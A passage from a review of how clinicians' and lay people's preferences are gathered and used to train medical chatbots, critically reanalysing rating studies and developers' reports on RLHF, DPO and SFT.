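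The paper presents this as surface features outweighing safety, but the gap is small. The surface features are length, clarity and completeness, and completeness is hardly superficial in medicine. A clinician who marked down the reassuring reply about sumatriptan as incomplete would be judging its safety. The two groups of features also overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the pseudo-R² by about 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by about 0.14.

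Refusals and advice to seek urgent care explained almost none of the voting, with a pseudo-R² of 0.0002. The text-matching rules found such replies in only about 1% to 7% of answers, so they couldn't have explained much whatever clinicians thought of them. The result therefore doesn't rule out that clinicians dislike cautious answers.

Comparisons between whole models are weaker evidence. The paper contrasts GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI that clinicians preferred to all others, with the more conservative Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second in preference. GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings and Gemini in 7.2%. Their preference scores of 0.82 and 0.73 imply that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini only about 52% of the time. The two models were therefore almost equally popular despite their different harmlessness ratings, which gives no sign that clinicians favour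 harmful answers. Even the difference in safety is uncertain, because the models faced different mixes of cases.

The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. If the calculation used preference scores, it would mean clinicians tend to prefer models that fail less often, which is the opposite of the paper's argument. If it used rank numbers, with 1 for the most preferred model, it would mean preferred models fail more often. The paper's figures for twelve models support neither reading. Recalculated from those figures, the correlation between preference scores and failure rates is −0.06, using either the values or their rank order. For accuracy failures, the correlation is −0.17. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, since the 95% confidence interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.6 to 0.5.

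Other totals in the paper are hard to reconcile too. The harmlessness failure rate is 22.0% on shorter questions and 36.9% on longer ones, yet none of the twelve models fails more than 18.0% of the time. On heart tracings, individual models fail 34.8% to 53.3% of the time, but the rate for the specialty as a whole is 89.9%. Failures seem to cluster by specialty, with 38.2% of answers failing in pathology and 0.5% in endocrinology. The pairwise results deserve more weight than any of these totals, because in each comparison one clinician judged two answers to the same question.

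As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reverse any vote in which the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then rank the models again. A developer could clean preference pairs the same way before training. In the 5,168 comparisons, this would change at most 6.1% of votes. It corrects lapses, but it does not address ties or dangers the clinician failed to recognise.

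### The reasons clinicians give

In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians why they preferred an answer. On their platform, a clinician types in a question, sees answers from two randomly chosen models, and picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. By November 2025, 357 users had made 1,571 choices among 12 models. Only 153 choices came with a written reason. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy.

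The study does not show that clinicians care more about detail than about accuracy. When both answers were correct, clinicians could not choose between them on accuracy, and the study has no independent record of how often that happened. Some clinicians did check the facts. One rejected an answer about a brain-tissue image because it described an abnormality that wasn't there, and another noticed that a model had cited a nonexistent reference.

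Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for formatting and for which model wrote each answer, length no longer had a detectable effect, although bold text and lists did. Clinicians may still prefer longer answers, because if they like a model for always writing at length, the analysis may count that preference as part of the model's general quality. Winning answers were also longer than losing ones in MOOVE. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on either set of votes could learn to favour long answers.

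### Physicians relabel the public's choices

Lyu and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between physicians' preferences and those of general users. They gathered 103,575 questions with paired answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, and from another preference dataset. They used GPT-5.1 to select the 7,034 medical pairs, which physicians then relabelled. The existing labels mostly reflected general users' judgements.

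The three physicians who saw each pair were unanimous 55.2% of the time and otherwise split two to one. Their kappa was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Physicians' choices matched the original labels only 60% to 64% of the time.

That match rate should be compared with how often two physicians agree with each other. Two physicians picked at random agree on every unanimous pair and a third of the time on split ones, or about 70% overall. Users agreed with physicians 6 to 10 percentage points less often than that. If physicians had to choose between two answers, 55.2% unanimity would allow a kappa of at most about 0.40. The printed kappa is slightly higher, so they may also have been allowed to call a tie.

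Lyu and colleagues interpret the gap as a systematic difference between clinical and lay preferences. They may be right, but careless labelling by users would produce the same numbers. Suppose every pair has one answer that physicians lean towards, and that each physician independently picks it 82% of the time and each user 69% of the time. Two physicians then agree about 70% of the time, and a physician and a user about 62% of the time, as in the data. The users in this example favour the same answers as the physicians, only less consistently, so with enough of their labels the physicians' answer would still win on every question.

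The match rate could equally well come from users who agree with physicians on most topics but consistently prefer the opposite answer on a few. Such reversals would do much more damage in training than noise. A breakdown by topic would help distinguish the two cases. Disagreement mainly about emergencies, for instance, would be far more worrying than occasional disagreement across all topics.

A user who disagrees with a physician may still be right. The questions include requests to edit medical text and help with insurance, where the person who asked may know best what they needed. But the relabelling shows that a developer who trains on public votes will get labels that differ from a physician's on more than a third of medical pairs. Lyu and colleagues replaced the users' labels with the physicians' majority choice before drafting the scoring criteria they used to train their models.

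### How agreement changes with the question

How much doctors disagree depends partly on what researchers ask them to judge. Comparing kappa values across studies is a poor way to measure this effect, because kappa also depends on the number of options, how evenly raters use them and how difficult the material is. Comparing the same raters' answers to two questions within one study is more informative.

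Beikzadeh and colleagues had six clinicians compare a therapy chatbot's answers with those of the model it was built from, on 100 questions. Agreement, measured by the same version of kappa, was 0.184 on which answer was safer and 0.048, barely above chance, on which was better overall. Kappa can be low because most votes go to one side, and clinicians did mostly favour the trained chatbot. But agreement was also higher on safety by a simpler measure. With ties left out, a clinician matched the majority of the others 80.0% of the time on safety and 65.5% of the time on overall preference. Perhaps clinicians agreed less on overall preference because each had to decide how much to weigh warmth against caution, which a question about safety partly settles.

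Raters do not always agree more when the question is narrower. In MOOVE, Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians agreed more on harmlessness than on accuracy, even though accuracy seems more objective. This may be because checking a drug dose or a guideline takes specialist knowledge that only some of the raters had.

Doctors can agree well when they look for specific errors. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, planted mistakes in step-by-step medical reasoning, such as an invented test result or a missing safety check. On a sample of 1,000 cases, physicians working independently gave the same verdict on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. Planted errors may be easier to spot than those a chatbot makes. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three raters judged whether answers dealt appropriately with gaps in the patient's details. They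 reached a kappa of 0.64, but with only 50 items the confidence interval is wide, from 0.47 to 0.79.

Physicians may disagree about an ethical dilemma without any of them being wrong. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians 50 cases with two medically reasonable options each, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Neither option won more than 70% of the votes in 24 of the cases, and kappa was 0.244. The researchers designed the cases to force a trade-off between values, so these results are weak evidence of how much physicians disagree in ordinary practice.

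Differences in values matter for preference training because adding raters cannot average them away. If physicians split 55 to 45 on a case and the reference model recommends each option half the time, a model trained at β = 0.1 would give the majority's advice about 88% of the time and the minority's about 12%. Existing chatbots already behave much like this. Chandak and colleagues ran each case ten times on each of twelve models, and the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases.

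Even with written criteria, physicians disagree about whether an answer meets them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed more often on criteria about emergency referral (25.8%) and most often on those about asking for missing context (30.0%).

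The particular case or chance accounted for 81.8% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as how strictly they graded, accounted for only 2.4%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so a developer cannot expect to resolve the disagreement by screening out bad raters.

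Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Giving raters fuller questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that this factor explains only about 3% of the variation.

### Lay people's trust in accurate and inaccurate answers

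Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether lay people notice when a medical answer is inaccurate in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. By their ratings, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy. The researchers drew 30 answers from each group and 30 from the doctors.

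In one experiment, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about chance, and rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right. In another, 96 participants each judged ten answers without knowing the source. The table gives their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5 except in the first row.

| Participants' judgement | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
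|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated accurate AI answers significantly higher than doctors' answers on validity, trustworthiness and completeness. Inaccurate AI answers also had higher average ratings than doctors' answers, but those differences could be due to chance. The results therefore show that participants did not rate inaccurate AI answers below doctors' answers, but not that they preferred them. Participants were somewhat sensitive to quality, rating accurate AI answers slightly higher than inaccurate ones on every measure of approval.

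Clarity might explain the ratings. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97, against 4.48 for inaccurate AI answers and 4.58 for accurate ones. Some of the doctors' replies read like hurried notes, with spelling mistakes and missing words. Length cannot explain the ratings, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A lay reader could easily take that for a balanced reply, although the surgery does not treat the problem.

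Some answers in the "inaccurate" group may have been acceptable. An answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes" counted as low accuracy, so the group includes answers that physicians doubted but did not reject. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have lowered their ratings. Three physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers significantly lower, but six others who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, so the doctors' answers were not a gold standard.

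In a further experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants at random that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI. The doctor label increased trust in accurate AI answers but had no detectable effect on trust in inaccurate ones. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports that online participants rated a chatbot's replies above physicians' replies for quality, liking and trust, but perceived more empathy in any reply they believed a physician had written.

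The researchers in that study also coded the language of the replies. The chatbot's replies were less directive and contained more validation and more praise for seeking help. If lay raters reward this style, training on their votes would strengthen it. That could be a problem for the patient with the tight chest, who needs a plain instruction to call an ambulance.

*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes an earlier comparison of chatbot and physician replies to 195 online questions, in which health professionals preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. The chatbot's replies were also much longer.

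In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three patients with inflammatory bowel disease and three specialists compared the same answers to 263 questions about the disease. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and from a book written largely by specialists, so the human answers were prepared far more carefully than a typical forum reply. Raters chose ChatGPT's answers in 48.4% of all comparisons. The doctors rated the book's answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate. Both groups rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete. These results would fit patients mistaking completeness for accuracy, but they are only suggestive because each group had three raters and the differences in accuracy were small.

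In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated 90 answers from newer models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to questions from a Reddit forum. The lay ratings were uniformly favourable and differed little between the models. Ratings this uniform provide little signal for preference training. They are not in themselves evidence of overtrust, however, because all three models may have answered well and the researchers did not include answers they knew to be wrong.

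Lay people's trust in a chatbot can depend on the kind of question it is answering. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. For messages that called for a medical decision, 49% of the chatbot's ratings were "not trustworthy" or "slightly trustworthy", compared with 7% of the physicians'. For messages that asked for general information, the panel trusted the two about equally. Lay raters may be more useful judges of answers to some kinds of question than others, and an average over all questions would hide this.

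### From votes to a trained chatbot

Apart from Lyu and colleagues, who used physicians' choices as the starting point for scoring criteria, none of these researchers trained a chatbot on the judgements they collected. The studies therefore show what raters prefer, but not how much of a preference remains after training or whether the resulting answers would harm patients. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, even the participants who said they would follow the advice were only imagining themselves as the patient.

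A rough calculation suggests that training could amplify a small preference. Those participants scored answers one at a time, but their trust scores imply preferences between answers. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, a participant would favour an accurate AI answer over an inaccurate one about 56% of the time, and an inaccurate AI answer over a doctor's about 55% of the time. If the reference model gives either answer equally often, training on a 55% majority at β = 0.1 would raise the favoured answer's share to about 88%. Votes from the same people could therefore make a chatbot more accurate when its developer pairs AI answers with each other, and less accurate when the developer pairs them with terse but correct replies from doctors. The calculation is only illustrative, because chance could explain the difference behind the 55% and the answers did not all address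 the same questions.

Clinicians' votes look more promising, because they mostly went to the answer with the better safety score. But MOOVE compared answers from different models, whereas developers often sample both answers from one model. Those answers are likely to be more alike in safety, so ties on harmlessness would be more common than the 42.0% in MOOVE, and more votes would depend on qualities such as clarity and length. A model can learn to be safer only from pairs in which the answers differ in safety and the rater notices the difference.

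Training also changes the answers raters would see. Elhassan and colleagues report that models' preference scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.62 for short answers but only 0.01 for long ones. The correlation between preference and harmlessness was 0.25 for short answers and −0.14 for long ones. These correlations come from about a dozen models and are very imprecise. If the pattern holds, though, training on clinicians' votes could push a chatbot towards long answers, where votes are least correlated with accuracy. This would be a case of overoptimisation. To detect it, a developer would need clinicians to rate the trained chatbot's own answers, scoring safety separately from preference.

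## Developers' reports on models trained with doctors' ratings

Several development teams have trained chatbots with clinicians' help, which most rating studies do not do. Their reports are the best record of how doctors take part in preference fine-tuning, because they usually describe the raters, the instructions and the training method. The reports also show that developers often use the term "human preference" when no clinician compared two answers.

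### Doctors who rank or label answers

In *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe one of the first medical chatbots to go through the whole RLHF sequence, a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters. Six medical postgraduates and physicians independently ranked its answers, four to a question, and another medical expert resolved disagreements. Each ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs. The authors report 20,000 ranked "sentences" in one place and 20,000 data samples in another, so the total could be anything from 30,000 to 120,000 pairs.

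The annotators applied nine criteria in order of importance: accuracy, patient safety, ethics, understanding the question, clarity, asking for missing details, coherence, consistency and a warm tone. This order stops annotators from choosing a warm reply over a correct one, provided they know which is correct. Accuracy and safety can still conflict, as in the sumatriptan example. Annotators who followed the order literally would choose the accurate but reassuring reply over the one that gets the drug wrong but sends the patient to hospital.

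For some questions, all four answers contained errors, so even the top-ranked answer was flawed. Yang and colleagues rewrote these answers by hand to say that the model did not know. They then trained a reward model on the rankings, which took 5 hours on four GPUs, and ran PPO for another 46 hours.

Zhongjing's developers compared versions of the model with and without the RLHF stage on held-out dialogues. Safety and answer length improved most, and professionalism and fluency only a little. Medical experts judged safety, while GPT-4 judged professionalism and fluency. Few teams ran such a test, but this one is hard to interpret. "Safety" here includes accuracy, so the gain could be in either. The experts could also consult GPT-4's safety judgment before giving their own. Even the version without the RLHF stage was built on Ziya-LLaMA, a general model that had already gone through RLHF. The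 annotators' instructions ruled out overly brief language, so the reward model may have learned to favour long answers.

One of the paper's own examples shows how easily a development team can miss a convincing error. A patient had a peeling, itchy rash for five months. HuatuoGPT, a rival chatbot, advised the patient to stop taking loratadine because antihistamines might make an allergic reaction worse, then suggested cetirizine, which is also an antihistamine. Antihistamines normally relieve allergic symptoms. Yang and colleagues criticised the reply for giving a diagnosis and a prescription without asking questions first, but they did not mention the contradiction, and they praised Zhongjing for rather similar advice.

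In *MedGo*, Zhang and An (2024) had doctors mark a model's answers as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The model was built on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, and the questions were ones that physicians commonly meet in practice. The team collected about 10,000 of these labels and used them for DPO. With single-answer labels, unlike rankings, a doctor can reject every answer. However, DPO needs two answers to the same question, and Zhang and An do not explain how they turned single labels into pairs. If they kept only questions that had both an acceptable and an unacceptable answer, they may have had far fewer than 10,000 pairs.

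MedGo's developers did not test it without the DPO stage. The finished model scored 78.6% on ClinicalQA, their own set of multiple-choice questions, against 65.3% for Qwen2 and 74.3% for GPT-4o. But it had also been through further pretraining on about 14 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of medical text, then SFT on data that included about 50,000 physician-checked question-and-answer pairs and questions generated from 150,000 drug leaflets. These seem likelier sources of a gain in factual recall than the DPO stage's 10,000 verdicts on whole answers. The test may also be easier than it looks, because a model could gain some marks by recognising human wording. A person supplied one option for each question, presumably the correct one, and GPT-4 generated the other three.

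Doctors at Shanghai East Hospital now use MedGo and give about 1,000 pieces of feedback a day. At that rate, the hospital collects as many judgements in ten days as the team used for training. Zhang and An plan to use this feedback for further fine-tuning, but the paper has no results from it yet.

Some later teams have tried to reserve clinicians' time for difficult cases. In *MentalHospital*, clinicians train an AI evaluator and see only the cases on which it has low confidence. This is efficient if the evaluator's errors are mostly low-confidence ones, but clinicians never see its confident errors. When a clinician picks one of five candidate assessments, the developers also treat every other candidate with the same score as preferred, even if it reached that score by faulty reasoning.

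### Med-PaLM's training

Google's Med-PaLM is often mistakenly cited as an example of medical RLHF. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), for instance, lists it under RLHF as a model fine-tuned with physician feedback. The paper that introduced Med-PaLM, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), describes a procedure that used no preference pairs or reward model.

Five clinicians in the United States and Britain wrote example answers to consumer health questions. They dropped questions they felt they could not answer ideally, which left 40 examples. The developers used these for what they call instruction prompt tuning. They placed a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable numbers, in front of the usual written instructions and examples. Training changed only those numbers, to make the clinicians' answers more probable, and left the underlying model, Flan-PaLM, unchanged.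 Because this method aims to imitate good answers, it is much closer to SFT than to RLHF.

The confusion may come from the evaluation, in which clinicians did rate answers. One of nine clinicians rated each answer on 12 questions, including how severe and how likely any harm would be. Five lay people in India separately judged whether answers were helpful and addressed what the person wanted to know. The developers did the extra tuning because earlier ratings of this kind had exposed weaknesses in Flan-PaLM. They never used the ratings as training data, so Med-PaLM's results are not evidence for or against RLHF.

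Acikgoz and colleagues later used the rating questions in preference training for Hippocrates, adapting them as instructions for GPT-4 to choose between answers. They call the result a "medical doctor preference dataset", although GPT-4 made the choices and doctors checked 250 of them.

### Doctors' replies in place of doctors' comparisons

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* that an AI model did the scoring for HuatuoGPT, although *PediatricsGPT* (2024) says it was trained with human feedback. About 96,000 of the 226,000 medical examples used for SFT came from real doctors' replies and consultations, often after a language model had polished them, and ChatGPT generated the rest. The team wanted a chatbot that would ask questions and commit to a diagnosis as doctors do, with ChatGPT's patient tone and fuller explanations.

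Next, the partly trained model wrote several answers to each question. A language model such as ChatGPT scored them for informativeness, coherence, fit with human preferences, and accuracy judged against the real doctor's diagnosis. These scores trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. Giving the AI judge the diagnosis is sensible because it supplies information the judge might otherwise lack, but this safeguard is only as good as the doctor's reply. One reply that the paper shows from its doctors' data recommends metformin to a patient with diabetes and adds that the drug prevents cancer and prolongs life, neither of which researchers have established.

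Physicians who compared the finished model with ChatGPT preferred it on 52% of 100 single questions and in 58% of 50 longer consultations, but both results could easily be chance. The model won 10.5% of the time against GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues assessed the reinforcement-learning stage using example conversations, in which the full version asked patients follow-up questions and the version without that stage asked none. That difference could matter a great deal to the patient with chest tightness, whom nobody has yet asked about a history of heart disease. A few examples cannot show how consistently the model asks follow-up questions, or whether it asks the right ones.

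*IvyGPT* (2023) describes a reward model in almost the same words, except that a "human" did the scoring. It does not identify the scorers as doctors. Readers often have only a single word like this to tell them whether clinicians shaped a model.

*PediatricsGPT* describes its preference data as containing human preferences, but the developers built the pairs without asking anyone to choose between answers. They made the preferred answers by rewriting existing ones in a warmer style, and used a less capable medical chatbot to write the rejected ones. The dataset has 15,556 items. Such pairs are easy to produce, but a model may learn little about safety from them. A weaker model's answer is likely to be worse in many obvious ways, so the model being trained can learn to avoid such answers without learning to recognise a subtle danger. Once it ranks the pairs correctly by a wide margin, further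 DPO training on them may also add little.

This team tested the model without its preference step, which combined DPO with a loss term for imitating the preferred answers. Three doctors, paid $300 each, compared the versions with ChatGPT on five sets of questions and decided by majority vote.

| Question set | Wins over ChatGPT, full model | Wins without the preference step |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatric knowledge | 56% | 53% |
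| Paediatric diagnosis | 44% | 41% |
| Paediatric treatment | 38% | 36% |
| General medicine (CMD) | 40% | 38% |
| General medicine (webMedQA) | 45% | 41% |

The gain is small but appears in all five question sets. With 300 questions per set, chance alone could move a win rate by several points, so no single row is convincing. The doctors also gave a single verdict covering professionalism, factual accuracy and safety. Some of the extra votes might be due to a warmer style, since the preferred answers differed from ordinary ones mainly in style.

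Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024), in *Med42-v2*, also describe aligning a clinical model with human preferences, but they used general-purpose datasets in which AI models had judged the answers. They did this partly to make the chatbot less reluctant to answer medical questions. The preference data included no clinician's assessment of the risks of that change.

### A full pipeline with privacy guarantees

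Doctors' replies usually come from conversations with real patients, and a chatbot may memorise parts of them. Bhujel built PrivMedChat to limit this risk with differential privacy, which bounds how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Formally, take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set of possible outcomes S, training must satisfy

P(S given D) ≤ exp(ε) × P(S given D′) + δ

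A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, including a record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ, which Bhujel set at 0.00001. At ε = 7, the limit is about 1,100 times.

To protect privacy, the training procedure limits how much each example can affect an update, then adds random noise. Bhujel applied it to SFT, the reward model and PPO, and added up the privacy loss from the three stages. The guarantee covers individual training examples, so protection is weaker than the headline figure for a patient whose conversation supplied several of them.

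The models trained with privacy protection were clearly less accurate than those trained without it. On 500 biomedical research questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", the base model scored 55.4%, mostly by answering "yes". Ordinary SFT raised the score to 64.2%, and ordinary PPO after SFT gave 63.6%. The four private versions of the full pipeline scored between 53.6% and 55.2% and went back to answering "yes" most of the time. Bhujel also ran six kinds of attack designed to reveal whether a record was in the training data. The attacks did little better than chance against both the private and the ordinary models, so the tests showed no practical benefit from the privacy guarantee at this scale.

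The safety results are mixed. Without privacy protection, adding PPO to SFT cut hallucinations from 11 of 500 answers (2.2%) to 4 (0.8%) but raised harmful advice from 1 answer (0.2%) to 6 (1.2%). Either change could be due to chance. With privacy protection, the averages moved in the same directions, from 2.3% to 1.9% for hallucinations and from 0.25% to 0.50% for harmful advice. Bhujel concludes that the RLHF stage improves safety, but these results do not establish that. They also come from automatic rules, which Bhujel acknowledges cannot replace clinicians. The models advised emergency care in about 4% to 5% of answers, but nobody can work out how many emergencies they missed without knowing how many of the 500 patients needed that care.

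A panel of three AI judges produced more favourable results, scoring the private RLHF model at 3.1 for safety against 2.57 for private SFT. The higher score may reflect improvements that the rules missed, or a bias towards the model's style. Clinicians' ratings of the same answers could have helped determine which, but the project used none.

### Learning from clinicians' edits

Many clinicians now use software that drafts a note from a recorded consultation, and they edit the draft before signing it. Each edit shows what an expert would change, and collecting the edits takes no extra time. A developer could train the model to imitate the edited notes, or use each draft and its edited version as a preference pair.

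In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) found a serious problem with training on doctors' edits. They examined 30,000 American consultations from a commercial note-writing product and estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the model's input does not support. These additions may still be correct. For example, a doctor might look at the heart tracing of a patient with chest tightness and add to the draft that it was normal. The model received only the recorded conversation, which did not contain that result. Training on many such edits can teach the model to report normal tracings for patients who never had a tracing taken.

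Real edits are confidential, so the researchers built a partly artificial dataset from 5,821 hospital stays. Three small open models drafted a summary of each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the summary that a clinician had written. The team then had nurse practitioners check 25 of these edits for realism, with three reviewers for each. Every edit was considered reasonable by most of its reviewers. The reviews took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes per judgement, compared with perhaps a minute in *ClinAlign*.

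Jeong and colleagues then used SFT to train each of the three models on the edited summaries. All three models got better at matching the medical terms in clinicians' own summaries but became less accurate, which a developer measuring only similarity to clinicians' writing would have missed. For the model based on Qwen, the score for matching medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while the score for factual accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

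To fix this, the developers undid unsupported edits before training. GPT-5.5 classified each edit. For one of the models, it agreed with clinicians on whether the input supported an edit in 78% of 150 cases. Training on the filtered summaries kept much of the improvement and largely preserved accuracy. In a final check on ten hospital stays, nurse practitioners compared each trained model's summary with the original model's. When training had used the raw edits, they found the original model's summary better supported by the records in 80% of cases. After filtering, they found the trained model's summary at least as well supported in 90%.

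A stricter filter also removed edits that seemed to reflect one clinician's personal style. It did less well in the nurse practitioners' check, with summaries at least as well supported in 60% of cases. When GPT-5.5 had to tell personal preferences from general improvements, it matched clinicians on only 52% of 25 edits, and the clinicians were unanimous on only 64%. Ten hospital stays are too few to rank the filters with confidence. The harm from raw edits is better established, because it appeared in all three models and on several measures. The main uncertainty is whether real edits, made in a hurry, would have the same effects as GPT-5.5's imitations.

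The same problem could affect DPO, because an unsupported addition would be part of the preferred version. It could also arise with ratings, because a doctor who remembers the patient may prefer an answer that happens to fit facts missing from the conversation.

### What the reports can establish

These projects show that a small team can involve clinicians, or at least use their words, at every stage of training. Yang and colleagues trained Zhongjing with six annotators and four GPUs. The reports are much weaker evidence that clinicians' judgements made the models safer.

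| System | Clinicians' part in training | Training step | Compared with a version without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongjing: Yang and colleagues | Ranked sets of four answers | Reward model and PPO | Yes |
| HuatuoGPT: Zhang and colleagues | Supplied replies and diagnoses | AI-scored reward model and reinforcement learning | Through examples |
| MedGo: Zhang and An | Labelled about 10,000 answers | DPO | No |
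| *PediatricsGPT* | None in choosing between answers | DPO with an imitation term | Yes |
| PrivMedChat: Bhujel | Supplied replies | Reward model and PPO | Yes |

When developers compare a finished medical chatbot with a rival, the two usually differ in base model, training text, example answers and preference step. MedGo's lead of 13.3 percentage points over Qwen2 therefore can't be credited to the preference step alone. Zhongjing and PediatricsGPT were each tested against a version trained without the preference step, which removes most of these differences and makes those tests more useful than rankings of finished chatbots.

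Even that kind of test cannot show whether it mattered that doctors did the ranking. Zhongjing's gain in safety came from adding rankings, a reward model, PPO and hand-written admissions of ignorance all at once. Medical students, lay people or GPT-4 might have produced a similar gain by ranking the same answers. To find out, the team would have had to train a second model on someone else's rankings and keep everything else the same, which none of these five teams did. They also did not vary the number of doctors' judgements, so a hospital planning a similar project cannot tell from their reports how many it would need.

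## Controlled comparisons of the training methods

Several research groups have trained the same base model in two or more ways on the same task, which removes most of the differences that make developers' reports hard to interpret. DPO often did better than SFT alone, usually by a modest amount, but it badly damaged the model in a study of infertility care. The results depended heavily on how the preferred and rejected answers differed. No clinician compared two answers to make the training pairs in the main studies, so these studies are much better tests of the training methods than of clinicians' preferences.

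### SFT and DPO on four clinical tasks

Savage and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with SFT. For each model, they picked the version that did best on a separate set of examples and continued training it with DPO. They used no more than 4,500 training examples per task, to stay within what a single hospital could realistically collect.

In the text classification task, a patient counted as having a possible urinary tract infection only if the description mentioned both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. For clinical reasoning, the models answered exam questions without seeing the answer options. They also summarised hospital discharge notes in two or three sentences. In the triage task, they read patients' messages to a clinic and decided whether each was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply.

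| Task and measure | Model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification (F1) | Llama | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning (correct) | Llama | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries (GPT-4's score out of 5) | Llama | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Triage: who should reply (F1) | Llama | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
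| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Triage: urgency (F1) | Llama | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

SFT alone classified text almost perfectly, and adding DPO did not improve the results. On clinical reasoning, DPO gave each model about 30 more correct answers out of 410, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. DPO also improved the choice of who should reply. The abstract and the results section give different figures for Mistral's SFT model on this task (0.52 and 0.58), but DPO improved on both.

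Urgency matters most for safety. Llama improved considerably on it, though perhaps only by raising fewer false alarms, while Mistral got slightly worse, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, whereas DPO lets a model recognise more complex patterns because it also learns from wrong answers. The triage results don't fit this explanation well. Each triage decision had only two possible answers, so the rejected answer was always the other one and gave the model no extra information. Yet F1 rose most for the choice of who should reply. That gain must have come from the way DPO uses the labels or from a second round of training. A second round of SFT would have helped to distinguish these two causes, although the researchers had already continued SFT until its validation error levelled off.

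The explanation is more plausible for the exam questions, because exam writers design wrong options to tempt people who half know the subject. A pair of one correct and one wrong option therefore contains information about which plausible answers to avoid.

### Correct answers in place of preferences

Very little of this training used clinicians' preferences in the usual sense. For text classification, physicians edited invented cases and supplied the diagnoses. One physician, the study's lead author, sorted all the triage messages. For clinical reasoning, the exam's answer key determined the preferred answers. In all three tasks, the preferred answer was the one marked correct, and the rejected answer was a wrong label or option.

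This may be an advantage, because an answer key is a better guide to accuracy than a vote, which can favour confident or long answers. But results based on an answer key don't show how well DPO works when trained on real clinicians' choices, which are noisier and reflect more than correctness. The triage study also left out ambiguous messages, on which clinicians would probably have disagreed most. And because the same physician labelled the test messages, the F1 scores measure agreement with one person.

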